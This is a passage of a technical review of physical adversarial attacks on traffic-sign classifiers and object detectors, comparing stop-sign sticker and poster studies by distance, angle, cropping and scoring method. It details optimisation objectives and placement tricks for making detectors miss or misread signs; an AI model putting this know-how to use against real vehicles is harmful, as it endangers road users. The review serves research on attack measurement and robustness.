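Even with perfectly realistic views, EOT can select a pattern that fails in an important view. Suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in nine views and 0.01 in the tenth, while pattern B gives it 0.6 in all ten. The average log probability is −0.47 for A and −0.51 for B, so EOT selects A, even though B fools the model in every view and A fails in one. If that view is the distant one that determines whether the car brakes, A is useless as a hiding attack.

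An attacker can instead optimise the worst view:

maximise over x̂: min<sub>t∈T</sub> log P(ŷ | t(x̂)), subject to the same limit ε

Here T is only a list of possible views, so how often each one occurs no longer matters. Under this objective, B is the better choice because its worst value is −0.51, compared with −4.6 for A.

Finding the worst view at every step is slow, and concentrating on one view at a time can make the calculation unstable. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives each type of transformation a weight and shifts weight towards those where the attack is doing badly. A penalty keeps the weights from moving too far apart. A very strong penalty makes them all equal, which is EOT, while removing the penalty puts all the weight on the worst case.

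They tested this digitally on small photographs, using the original and five altered versions of each, such as a flipped or cropped one. On one model, EOT succeeded on 85.05% of all versions, but it fooled the model on all six versions for only 55.88% of the photographs. Shifting the weights raised the average only slightly, to 85.65%, but raised the stricter score to 60.03%. The three other models showed similar gains of five to seven percentage points. The original photographs became slightly harder to attack and the flipped and cropped ones easier, as expected when the versions that are hardest to attack get more weight.

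Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, applied a similar idea to camouflage that hides a whole car from detectors. Three earlier methods based on EOT failed at similar camera angles, which Lou and colleagues attribute to the car's shape and the parts without camouflage. Their method divides the possible views into bins and keeps a running score, s, of how badly the attack does in each. It then samples bin i with probability:

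P(i) = exp(s<sub>i</sub>/τ) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub>/τ)

A large τ makes the sampling almost even, and a small one concentrates it on the hardest bins. In simulation, adding this step strengthened the attack on average, cutting the detectors' mean average precision from 0.097 to 0.068, where 0 means they never find the car. These averages do not measure how much the attack improved at the worst view, but the paper's plots of results by angle look flatter than those of earlier methods.

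The physical evidence is more limited. Lou and colleagues put the camouflage on a 1:24 model car and photographed it from 20 to 50 cm, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m for a full-size car. The camera was angled down at 30° or 60°, giving a view more like that from a building or a drone than from a following car. Average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.28, but the test did not separate the effect of sampling hard views from that of the method's more realistic rendering.

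Testers face the same choice between averages and worst cases. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that classifiers do much better on randomly rotated and shifted images than on the worst rotation and shift for each image. But reporting only the worst result can mislead, because small samples vary by chance. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time at every distance and angle, and a tester takes 20 independent photographs at each of 30 combinations of the two. There is about a 73% chance that at least one combination will show a success rate of 75% or less.

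The average and the worst result both ignore the order of the frames, which matters when a car waits for several detections before braking.

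## Cropped signs against whole scenes

In late July 2017, about two weeks after Lu and colleagues argued that changing views would protect cars, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) reported stop signs that a classifier misread from many positions. The signs were made with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations. The same team published a revised version of the paper in 2018, with Eykholt listed first. The 2017 results seemed to contradict Lu and colleagues directly, but the classifier received only pictures cropped to the sign. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues replied that the cropping had removed most of the difficulty.

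### A pattern built from photographs

EOT can simulate every view in software. Evtimov and colleagues instead photographed the sign from different distances and angles, and used software for other changes, such as lighting. For the poster attacks they took 34 photographs. As Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, later wrote it, the attacker's objective is:

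minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖<sub>p</sub> + NPS(M·δ) + E<sub>xᵢ∼X</sub> [J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

- δ is the pattern, and M is a mask that confines it to the sign or to part of the sign.
- ‖M·δ‖<sub>p</sub> measures the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily it counts.
- NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.
- xᵢ is one picture of the sign, drawn from the set of views X.
- Tᵢ moves, rotates or resizes the pattern to match the sign in that picture.
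- J is the error of the model f measured against the attacker's label y*, so reducing it pushes the model towards that label.
- E is the average over the pictures.

Evtimov and colleagues decided where to put stickers by first optimising a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty on the number of pixels it changed. The changes gathered in a few small regions. They then restricted the pattern to rectangles over those regions and optimised again, which produced solid black and white blocks.

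The team also adjusted the stickers by hand. When they shrank photographs taken from far away or from one side, the white areas mixed with neighbouring colours, so they made the stickers larger than calculated. They printed the white parts on photo paper, which reflects more light. The published success rates are therefore for patterns the team had already improved by trial and error.

### Fifteen positions, most of them close

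Evtimov and colleagues tested attacks on two classifiers in two stages, one with a stationary camera and one with a phone mounted on a moving car. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 common US signs, labelled 91% of ordinary test pictures correctly. GTSRB-CNN, a larger network trained on German signs with the German stop signs replaced by US ones, labelled 95.7% correctly.

The first stage used one picture of each altered sign from each of 15 positions. One poster covered a whole stop sign and looked slightly faded, while another altered only the arrow of a right-turn sign. The "art" stickers were the black and white rectangles, and the "graffiti" stickers spelled LOVE HATE. The table gives the number of positions where the classifier output the attacker's label. That label was a speed limit for the stop signs and "stop" for the right-turn sign.

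| Distance | Angles | Stop poster or art stickers, LISA-CNN | Art stickers, GTSRB-CNN | Right-turn poster, LISA-CNN | Graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft (1.5 m) | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 10 ft (3.0 m) | 0°, 15°, 30° | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 15 ft (4.6 m) | 0°, 15° | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 20 ft (6.1 m) | 0°, 15° | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
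| 25, 30 and 40 ft (7.6, 9.1 and 12.2 m) | 0° | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Success rate | | 100% | 80% | 73.33% | 66.67% |

A third of the grid's positions are at 5 feet and more than half are within 10 feet, while from 25 feet outwards the camera only faces the sign head-on. This uneven spread lowers the graffiti stickers' average, because they failed at four of the five positions at 5 feet and at one of the three at 10 feet, but worked everywhere farther out. Giving each of the seven distances equal weight would raise their success rate from 67% to 84%. Each position also has only one picture, so one changed label moves the rate by nearly seven percentage points.

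The art stickers worked against GTSRB-CNN at all seven head-on positions but at only five of the eight angled ones. Their effect did not decline steadily as the angle grew. At 10 feet, the classifier misread the sign from 0° and 30° but read it correctly from 15°, with 75% confidence, which a test that skipped 15° would not have shown.

The far positions also lack the viewing angles a car would have at those distances. If a sign is 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the viewing angle is about 14° at 40 feet and more than 20° at 25 feet. The grid includes angles like these only at 20 feet or closer.

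Evtimov and colleagues defended their choice of distances by noting that a car needs at least 5 feet to stop from 10 mph and about 45 feet from 30 mph. Those figures correspond to braking at about 6.6 m/s² with no delay. With a 1-second delay and gentler braking at 3 m/s², a car can stop within 40 feet, the longest distance in the grid, only from about 14 mph (22 km/h) or less. At 50 km/h it would need 46 m, nearly four times that distance.

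### The drive and the success formula

The second stage covered longer distances. Evtimov and colleagues started filming about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign and drove towards it along a straight track in a mostly empty car park, at between 0 and 20 mph, while a team member held the sign. They made two recordings for each attack and classified every tenth frame:

| Attack | Frames read as the attacker's label | Success rate |
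|---|---|---|
| Stop poster, LISA-CNN | 37 of 37 | 100% |
| Art stickers, LISA-CNN | 28 of 33 | 84.8% |
| Art stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 28 of 32 | 87.5% |

Sampling every fifteenth frame made no significant difference. The attack failed when the camera was within about 5 feet of the sign, too late for the car to react. The pattern was not designed for distances that short. On LISA-CNN, the art stickers therefore seem to have worked in every sampled frame that could have mattered to a driver, and the 84.8% success rate understates how effective they were.

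The five failures in two runs also suggest that the car was moving much more slowly than 20 mph near the sign. At 20 mph, a car covers 5 feet in 0.17 seconds. A phone filming at 30 frames per second would record about five frames in that time, so sampling every tenth frame would catch the car there at most once per run. Slowing down adds close frames to the average, and in these runs the attack failed in the close frames.

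The 32 to 37 frames that the team classified may cover only part of the approach. Even at a constant 20 mph, the 250-foot approach takes 8.5 seconds, so two runs at 30 frames per second would give about 51 sampled frames, and driving more slowly would give more. The overall rates also do not show how many of the classified frames came from long range.

The success formula leaves out any view in which the classifier misreads the clean sign. In both stages, the classifier read the clean signs correctly in every position and every sampled frame, so the rates are fractions of all the pictures. With a weaker classifier, the same rate could be based on far fewer views. If the classifier could read the clean sign from only five positions and the attack worked at four of them, the rate would be 80%, the same as for 12 out of 15. A tester should therefore report how many views the rate includes, and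 at which distances.

Applying the formula to a drive raises another problem because the clean and altered signs appear in separate recordings. The formula pairs sampled frames by their order in each recording, so if the car travels faster in one run, the paired frames come from different distances. This did not affect the result here because every clean frame passed, but a test in which some clean frames failed would need to match frames by measured distance.

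The formula also counts a misclassification as a success only if the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label. LISA-CNN misclassified the altered right-turn sign at all 15 positions, but as a stop sign, the attacker's target, at only 11. Counting any wrong label would raise the success rate from 73% to 100%.

Evtimov and colleagues left the rest of the car's control system out of their study, but they hypothesised that an attack with high success rates in both stages would probably work in most real driving conditions. Lu and colleagues disputed that inference.

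### The same signs in front of two detectors

For their October reply, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos that Evtimov and colleagues had released. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each one, whereas YOLO predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. Neither detector had been trained on adversarial examples.

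YOLO and Faster R-CNN both found every altered stop sign in the still pictures. In the videos, they found the signs with posters and stickers about as well as they found the real ones. Both did worse on small signs in the low-resolution video, and YOLO stopped detecting signs much earlier than Faster R-CNN as they looked smaller. Lu and colleagues then obtained full-resolution copies of the videos from Evtimov and colleagues and repeated the test. With the sharper video, YOLO improved, and Faster R-CNN found even small, distant signs accurately.

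Because the classifiers and detectors were tested on the same footage, differences in printing, weather, camera or route cannot explain why the classifiers failed while the detectors succeeded. The videos of clean signs also provided a control. But Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts, writing that the effects were so strong that there was "no point in significance testing". Their result rules out a large effect on these detectors. Without measurements, it would be harder to see a modest reduction in the distance at which YOLO first finds the sign, which could matter to a car that has to brake.

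The models also differed. Evtimov and colleagues had computed the patterns to fool LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and patterns often work less well on a model they were not made for. YOLO's 80 object classes include stop signs but not speed limit signs, so it could not have output the label the attacker wanted. So the detectors might have resisted the stickers even with perfectly cropped pictures.

### What cropping removes

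Lu and colleagues argued that the main reason was the cropping, which makes near and far signs the same size. With the camera assumed earlier, a stop sign is about 590 pixels wide at 5 feet and 74 pixels wide at 40 feet. Cropping each picture tightly and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes the sign about 32 pixels wide in both. The stationary test therefore varied the camera's distance eightfold but hardly changed the size of the sign the classifier received.

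Stretching the crop into a square also undoes part of the effect of a slanted view, because it restores the outline of a sign that a 60° view has narrowed. Lu and colleagues inferred that Evtimov and colleagues had cropped closely, partly from the tight boxes around the signs in their pictures.

But cropping doesn't remove all the effects of distance and angle. Enlarging a small image cannot restore lost detail, as Lu and colleagues acknowledged. With the same assumed camera, the sign is 12 pixels wide at 250 feet (76 m) and does not reach 32 pixels until the car is 28 m away. If the sampled frames included the start of the drive, the poster's 100% success rate is evidence that its pattern survived blurring. Some of the slant also remained after cropping. Evtimov and colleagues found that their stickers looked too narrow in resized pictures taken at steep angles, and had to widen them.

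A detector has to find the sign for itself, and its boxes are rarely exact. Researchers usually score a box by its intersection over union:

intersection over union = area shared by the predicted and true boxes ÷ total area the two boxes cover

A common test counts a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. If the predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the shared fraction is (1 − s)/(1 + s), which equals 0.5 when s is one third. The box can therefore miss by a third of the sign's width, or about 11 pixels in a 32-pixel crop, and still count as correct. In Graese and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, a one-pixel shift undid most of the attacks, though those attacks used much weaker patterns.

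Lu and colleagues thought that two other differences would help a detector resist attack. First, each cell of YOLO's grid covers at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times the area of the classifier's whole input, so an attacker might have to change more pixels. This applies to a sign close enough to fill a cell, but not to a distant one, which covers only a small part of it. Second, the detector also uses the sign's surroundings, such as its pole and the road, which the stickers do not alter.

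They also made a more theoretical argument. A pattern can keep working as two viewing angles and the sign's size vary only if the model makes similar mistakes throughout that three-dimensional set of views. They saw no reason why a network's errors should be so orderly, and found it simpler to suppose that close cropping had removed most of the variation. This argument is weaker than the others, because an attack doesn't require the model's errors to be orderly in general. The attacker searches for one pattern that causes similar errors across the views, and Athalye's cat picture had already fooled a classifier at many sizes and rotations.

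### The answer with random crops

In the 2018 version of their paper, Evtimov and colleagues confirmed that they had cropped each picture by hand. They then retested the art stickers with pseudo-random crops that kept most of the sign in the picture. The next table compares the results with those from the stationary test. An untargeted success is any wrong label.

| | Targeted, hand-controlled crop | Targeted, random crop | Untargeted, hand-controlled crop | Untargeted, random crop |
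|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 60% | 87% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues were right that the crop matters. It lowered the attack's success rate by 30 percentage points on one classifier and 20 on the other, counting only cases where the classifier gave the label the attacker chose. But the classifiers still misclassified the sign in at least 90% of cases, which is enough to make a car that relies on one miss a stop sign.

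Evtimov and colleagues did not report how often the classifiers misread clean signs in equally poor crops, a control that the untargeted results need. GTSRB-CNN's error rate rose from 87% to 100% when the crops became less accurate, although random cropping should make a carefully placed pattern less effective. Some of the extra errors may come from the cropping alone, or from chance in a small sample.

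These crops are fairly similar to what the classifier receives in one kind of car. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) describes how some sign-recognition systems first locate a sign and then pass that part of the picture to a separate classifier. In such a system, stickers can cause the classifier to misidentify a sign even when the first step locates it correctly. Lu and colleagues went too far in writing that an attack on a road-sign classifier posed "no particular threat", though they accepted that a classifier could be useful as part of a detector.

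### What each side established

Evtimov and colleagues showed that stickers on a real stop sign can make a classifier misread it from many positions, provided that something else has already located the sign. This was a substantial advance on the small prints from July. Lu and colleagues showed that two ordinary detectors still found the same signs, so the classifier results could not support a general claim about cars. But this comparison changed the model as well as the crop, so it did not show that cropping was the whole explanation. Running LISA-CNN on the boxes drawn by YOLO or Faster R-CNN would have separated the two causes.

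Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were "necessarily immune", only that nobody had yet shown an attack that worked on one. By December, both their team and Eykholt's had fooled detectors. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues accepted much of Lu's October argument. They reported that they had to simulate more conditions to fool a detector than to fool a classifier, including the sign's position in the scene.

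The dispute affects how readers should interpret a claim such as "effective from 250 feet" (76 m). In the drive-by test, a person cropped the sign from the frames at every distance, a task that a detector would perform in a car. YOLO v2 never found an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 m in Wang and colleagues' later test. If a car used that detector to supply the crops, its classifier would receive none during the first 56 m of a 76 m approach, so the attack's success on hand-cropped frames from that stretch would have no effect on the car.

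The choice of classifier can matter as much as the cropping. Pavlitska and colleagues trained three classifier designs separately on US and German signs and computed new attack patterns for each. They then pinned the printed signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. Their less conspicuous pattern succeeded in 100% of frames against the LISA-CNN design trained on US signs, but in only 1.71% against the same design trained on German signs. It succeeded in 0% of frames against a design that learns to realign the image before classifying it, with either dataset. In digital tests, general-purpose image classifiers were usually harder to fool than the specialised designs from 2017.

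Researchers still use those designs. *The Outline of Deception*, for example, scored its cropped photographs with GTSRB-CNN in December 2025. Complete systems can give different results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial systems and found that existing attacks could work every time against certain functions but succeeded much less often overall. One likely reason is that many of these systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so an attack that takes effect later in the approach may come too late.

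## Detectors tested across distances and angles

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues reported that two standard detectors still recognised stop signs covered with attack stickers. Two months later, three of the same researchers had made a stop sign that a detector missed. They and others then began to measure how the camera's position affects such attacks. Several results contradict Lu and colleagues' expectation that an attack would weaken as the sign got farther away.

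### The sceptics' own stop sign

Lu and colleagues computed three patterns to hide a stop sign from the detector Faster R-CNN. When they pasted the patterns into video, each one hid the sign in at least 90% of frames. They then printed the patterns 30 inches wide, stuck them to a real stop sign and filmed it while driving past.

The two milder patterns had little effect overall. Faster R-CNN found the sign printed with the first pattern in 65% of frames and the one with the second in 43%, compared with 58% and 48% for a clean sign nearby. The third pattern altered the sign much more heavily, and Faster R-CNN found that sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%) and the clean one in 151 of 205 (74%). The table shows how many frames contained a detection at each distance, which the paper gives as far, medium or near rather than in metres.

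| Background and print | Far: altered | Far: clean | Medium: altered | Medium: clean | Near: altered | Near: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, dark print | 0 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 4 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Trees, bright print | 0 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 1 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Sky, dark print | 14 of 27 | 20 of 27 | 3 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
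| Sky, bright print | 0 of 28 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Total | 14 of 89 | 48 of 85 | 8 of 51 | 40 of 51 | 56 of 69 | 63 of 69 |

The pattern worked best at far and medium range and had little effect close up. In July, the same researchers had expected the opposite, with the car recognising the sign before the pattern began to work. With these results, a vote over recent frames would start with wrong answers, and the correct ones might arrive after the car had to decide whether to brake. The table does not give the distances in metres needed to tell whether they would come too late.

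The bottom row of results, for the bright print against the sky, is weak evidence at long range because the detector missed the clean sign there too. Without that row, the pattern still had a large effect at long range, where Faster R-CNN found the altered sign in 14 of 61 frames and the clean sign in 48. At medium range, it found the altered sign in 8 of 38 frames and the clean sign in all 38. Near the sign, it found the altered version in 34 of 45 frames and the clean version in all 45.

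The clean sign was 20 inches wide, so it looked as small as a 30-inch sign 1.5 times farther away. The detector would probably have found a full-size clean sign in more of the far frames, in which case the table understates the attack's effect at that distance. The difference in size may also explain some odd results with the milder patterns. In one set of medium-range frames against the sky, the detector found the altered sign in 9 of 11 frames and the clean sign in none of 13.

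The milder patterns often hid distant signs in front of trees from the detector, although Lu and colleagues wrote that these patterns fooled it only occasionally. In the three runs in front of trees that included a clean sign, Faster R-CNN found the altered signs in 13 of 51 far frames and the clean ones in 47 of 51. At medium range, it found the altered signs in 36 of 39 frames. The overall average hides this strong effect at far range, where a car may have to decide how to respond.

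Poor contrast cannot fully explain why the detector missed the heavily altered sign. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected in *ShapeShifter* that the sign contrasted so little with its background that even a person would find it hard to see. Background did matter close up, where the detector found the sign in 8 of 18 frames against trees and 48 of 51 against the sky. At medium range, however, the detector missed the dark print against the sky in 10 of 13 frames, while it found the clean sign in all 13.

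Losing fine detail did not weaken the heavy pattern either. When Lu and colleagues halved the resolution of the footage and enlarged it again, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 72 frames, down from 78. They concluded that fooling a detector takes a large change to the sign, and suggested that having to predict a bounding box gives detectors some natural protection. In their digital tests, patterns confined to one part of the sign worked only occasionally, and only on distant signs.

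### Posters and stickers from 30 feet

Eykholt and colleagues had more success with small patterns. They covered a stop sign with a full-size poster, or put two rectangular stickers on it, and filmed it from 30 feet (9.1 m) away until it was out of view. They designed both patterns to fool YOLO v2, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

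| | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

For YOLO v2, these rates resolve the doubt raised in October, but only at close range. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² after a 1-second delay can stop within 9.1 m only if it is travelling at about 18 km/h or less.

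The videos also include frames in which the sign was partly out of view, and YOLO v2 detected the sign with stickers very often in those frames. The poster did not have this problem, probably because part of its pattern always stayed visible. When the sign is partly out of view, the car is too close for a detection to help it brake, so the 63.5% rate may understate how well the stickers worked earlier in the approach. This cannot be confirmed from the paper, which gives one rate per video, with no breakdown by distance and no rate for a clean sign.

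The outdoor results for Faster R-CNN also depend on the confidence threshold for counting a detection. Eykholt and colleagues used a version with a default threshold of 80%, so a stop sign detected with 70% confidence counted as missed. Their threshold for YOLO v2 was 10%. Lowering the Faster R-CNN threshold could only have reduced the miss rates of 40.2% and 18.9%. Researchers comparing detectors therefore have to report each threshold, and preferably use the one the car uses.

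The team also tried an appearing attack, in which stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 report stop signs. The attack succeeded in 25% to 79% of frames across several independent videos, all filmed within 10 feet. The team found it more sensitive than the hiding attack to the surroundings and to camera movement. Still, the hiding results might also vary between repeats, and a single rate per setting can't show by how much.

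### Fifteen positions and three drives

Chen and colleagues photographed altered stop signs from the same 15 positions that Evtimov and colleagues had used for classifiers, at 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12.2 m) and up to 60° to the side. They reported the output of the Faster R-CNN detector at each position. One pattern was meant to make the detector report a person, and another a sports ball. A third, untargeted pattern was meant to make it report anything but a stop sign. Each pattern came in a strong and a faint version. The table gives the number of positions where the detector reported nothing or gave a wrong label higher confidence than "stop sign".

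| Pattern | Strong version | Faint version |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 14 of 15 (93%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Sports ball | 14 of 15 (93%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Untargeted | 11 of 15 (73%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Fainter patterns did worse, though the team printed the strong and faint versions on different printers, which may explain part of the gap. When only the attacker's chosen label counts as a success, the strong "person" pattern succeeded at 87% of positions and the strong "sports ball" pattern at 40%.

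Only two of the six signs worked at 45°, and none worked at 60°. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures at 60° to not having simulated slanted views when they computed the patterns. The grid includes these two angles only at 5 feet, so it does not show whether the patterns would also have failed at 60° from farther away.

Distance had no consistent effect. With the strong untargeted pattern, the detector detected a clock with 99% confidence at all seven positions from 10 to 20 feet. At 25 feet it detected the stop sign with 91% confidence, and at 30 feet it detected nothing. At 40 feet it detected the sign again with 30% confidence, which was at the threshold. The faint sports ball pattern worked at all five positions at 20 feet or more but at only three of the ten closer ones. The faint person pattern failed at all three positions beyond 20 feet.

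An attack's measured success also depends on the scoring rule, because Faster R-CNN can put several boxes around one object and may report both a person and a stop sign in the same place. Chen and colleagues also counted the photographs in which the detector reported a stop sign at all, even if a wrong label scored higher. By that count, the detector reported a stop sign for the strong person sign in three photographs instead of one, which reduces the attack's success from 93% to 80%. This stricter count is the relevant one for a car that stops whenever it detects a stop sign.

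For the drives, the team placed a real stop sign beside the altered one in a car park. They started about 200 feet (61 m) away and approached at 5 to 15 mph (8 to 24 km/h) while a phone on the windscreen recorded 24 frames per second. Faster R-CNN recognised the real sign in every frame of all three videos. It gave these results for the strong patterns:

| Pattern | Total frames | Stop sign | Other label | Nothing detected |
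|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is the strongest early evidence that a printed pattern can hide a sign from a detector over a whole approach. Because the clean sign was in the same frames, poor light or low resolution cannot explain the misses. The phone recorded in 4K, with twice as many pixels across as the camera assumed earlier. If its field of view was the same, the sign was about 30 pixels wide at 61 m instead of 15, before any downscaling by the detector. An ordinary car camera might capture less of the detail that both the attack and the detector rely on.

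The untargeted pattern failed at 25 and 40 feet in the indoor photographs, but the detector never recognised the sign as the car drove through those distances. The two tests used different cameras and lighting, and one result per position is too few to show whether the indoor failures were typical.

The patterns were also specific to the model. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 photographs of each strong sign through seven other detectors. Six of them found the untargeted sign in all 15. Results for the person pattern varied much more. One version of Faster R-CNN found that sign in one photograph, while another found it in all 15.

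### Checking the claim of 25 m and 60°

Zhao and colleagues later tested YOLO v3 at longer range. In their abstract, they report a success rate of up to 92.4%, at distances from 1 to 25 m and angles of up to 60° to either side. These figures come from more than one test. The 92.4% comes from an indoor video in which the camera faced the sign throughout, and the same attack had a success rate of 53% outdoors. The angle results come from a separate outdoor test, in which the team filmed each 5 m band from 5 to 25 m at 0°, 30°, 45° and 60°.

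They repeated that test with a clean sign. The two results can be combined to estimate how many of the frames in which the detector could find a sign the attack spoiled:

share of detectable frames hidden = (clean detection rate − altered detection rate) ÷ clean detection rate

The formula assumes that the detector never finds the altered sign in a view where it would miss the clean one.

| Part of the test | Altered sign missed | Clean sign missed | Share of detectable frames hidden |
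|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 m, all angles | 70% | 0.5% | 70% |
| 20 to 25 m, all angles | 89% | 15% | 87% |
| 0°, 5 to 25 m | 60% | 2% | 59% |
| 60°, 5 to 25 m | 83% | 9% | 81% |

Controlling for missed clean signs barely changes the pattern of results. YOLO v3 found clean signs less often at long range and wide angles, but in those conditions the stickers also hid more of the signs it could otherwise have found. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the detector is harder to fool up close because it recognises nearby signs better. The sceptics' heavily altered sign showed the same trend on Faster R-CNN.

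Their appearing attack, a 60 cm poster that YOLO v3 mistook for a stop sign, worked less well as distance increased. The other attack had worked better with distance, even though both targeted the same detector with similar methods. On a cloudy day, the poster succeeded in over 98% of frames at every angle from 5 to 10 m, but did worse at long range and wide angles. On a sunny day, its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 m, which the team attributed to reflections.

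On a straight road, a car sees the sign almost face-on until it is close, so the 0° result, a success rate of 60%, is the closest match for most of the approach. The good results at 60° have little bearing on this case. Steeper angles at long range matter more at bends and junctions.

A range of 25 m is also short for a hiding attack. Zhao and colleagues compare their distances with a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, which leaves out the delay before the brakes act. A 1-second delay adds nearly 17 m, for a total of about 37 m. With the same delay, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² can stop within 25 m only if it is travelling at about 35 km/h or less.

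They claimed the longest range of any attack on a detector and credited ShapeShifter with only 12 m and 15°. But 12 m was the farthest distance in ShapeShifter's indoor photographs, and its driving tests began at about 61 m. Two of its patterns also worked at 45°, although ShapeShifter tested that angle only from about 1.5 m away.

Two other measurements show how much the set-up can change a success rate:

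- Taking the sign off its pole made it easier to hide. Outdoors, the success rate against YOLO v3 rose from 53% to 76.6%. Tests with a sign held in the hand or fixed to a wall may therefore exaggerate an attack.
- Success varied a lot within a video. Outdoors, all but one style of sticker hid the sign from YOLO v3 in more than half of all frames. In the best 100 consecutive frames beyond 10 m, about 3.3 seconds of video, the rate was over 93%. Choosing the best stretch afterwards favours the attacker, but a long run of misses is also what would defeat a vote over recent frames.

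In drives starting 25 m away, at about 6 and 30 km/h, the hiding attack worked in 60% to 75% of frames and the appearing attack in 63% to 81%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some newer tests give results for each distance on several current detectors. The November 2025 paper *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested DiffSign, a poster that looks like street art or a logo but makes detectors report a traffic sign. On a sunny day, with the camera facing the poster, these were the shares of frames in which four of the seven detectors reported a stop sign:

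| Distance | YOLO v4 | YOLO v5 | YOLO v11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 to 15 m | 93% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| 15 to 20 m | 44% | 99% | 87% | 100% |
| 20 to 25 m | 32% | 97% | 41% | 100% |
| 25 to 30 m | 17% | 81% | 62% | 100% |

The poster was designed to fool YOLO v5 but worked better on Faster R-CNN, so patterns no longer have to be as specific to one detector as those from 2018. The paper suggests that YOLO v4 may be poor at finding small objects. Filming a real stop sign at the same distances would test that. If YOLO v4 also found the real sign in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 m, the poster would work as well as a real sign at that range.

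Across all distances and angles, the success rate for the stop sign poster fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. The rate for a poster imitating a 5 km/h speed limit sign stayed above 96% in all conditions, so the effect of darkness on one sign cannot be assumed to hold for another.

The same team also retested an earlier attack they call SIB, evidently the poster from *Seeing isn't Believing*. It worked only to about 15 m against YOLO v3, the model it was designed to fool. Zhao and colleagues had reported over 80% success face-on out to 25 m on a cloudy day, but a rapid decline beyond 15 m in sunshine. The retest agrees better with the sunny result, which suggests the longer range depended on favourable light.

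Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, put a spinning near-infrared display in front of a sign. People cannot see its light, but a camera without an infrared filter can. The team filmed for 30 seconds at each of four distances and scored the videos with ten classifiers and two detectors. With a display 30 cm across, showing either a full circle or two sectors, the detectors misread the stop sign in these shares of frames:

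| Detector and shape | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, circle | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11, two sectors | 0% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN, circle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, two sectors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The attack again worked better from farther away. As a control, Kühr and colleagues spun the display with its lights off, and almost every model made few or no errors. The exception was ResNet-50, a general-purpose classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, which still made errors at 15 and 20 m. The attack's 100% success rates against it at those distances therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the light.

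They also put the lit circle in a deliberately poor place on the stop sign. A ResNet-50 trained on German signs misread it in 1% of frames at 5 m, 5% at 10 m, 86% at 15 m and 100% at 20 m. So even a poorly placed bright spot can make a model misread a small, distant sign. To measure what the attacker's optimisation adds, a test needs a second control, such as a random pattern of the same size and brightness.

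Other recent tests cover much shorter ranges. *The Outline of Deception* tested small prints 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, at 0° and 15° to either side. The classifiers read every clean print correctly, so distance and angle alone did not cause errors. The attack's success rate was 78.3% on the model used to make the patterns, and was similar at all three angles.

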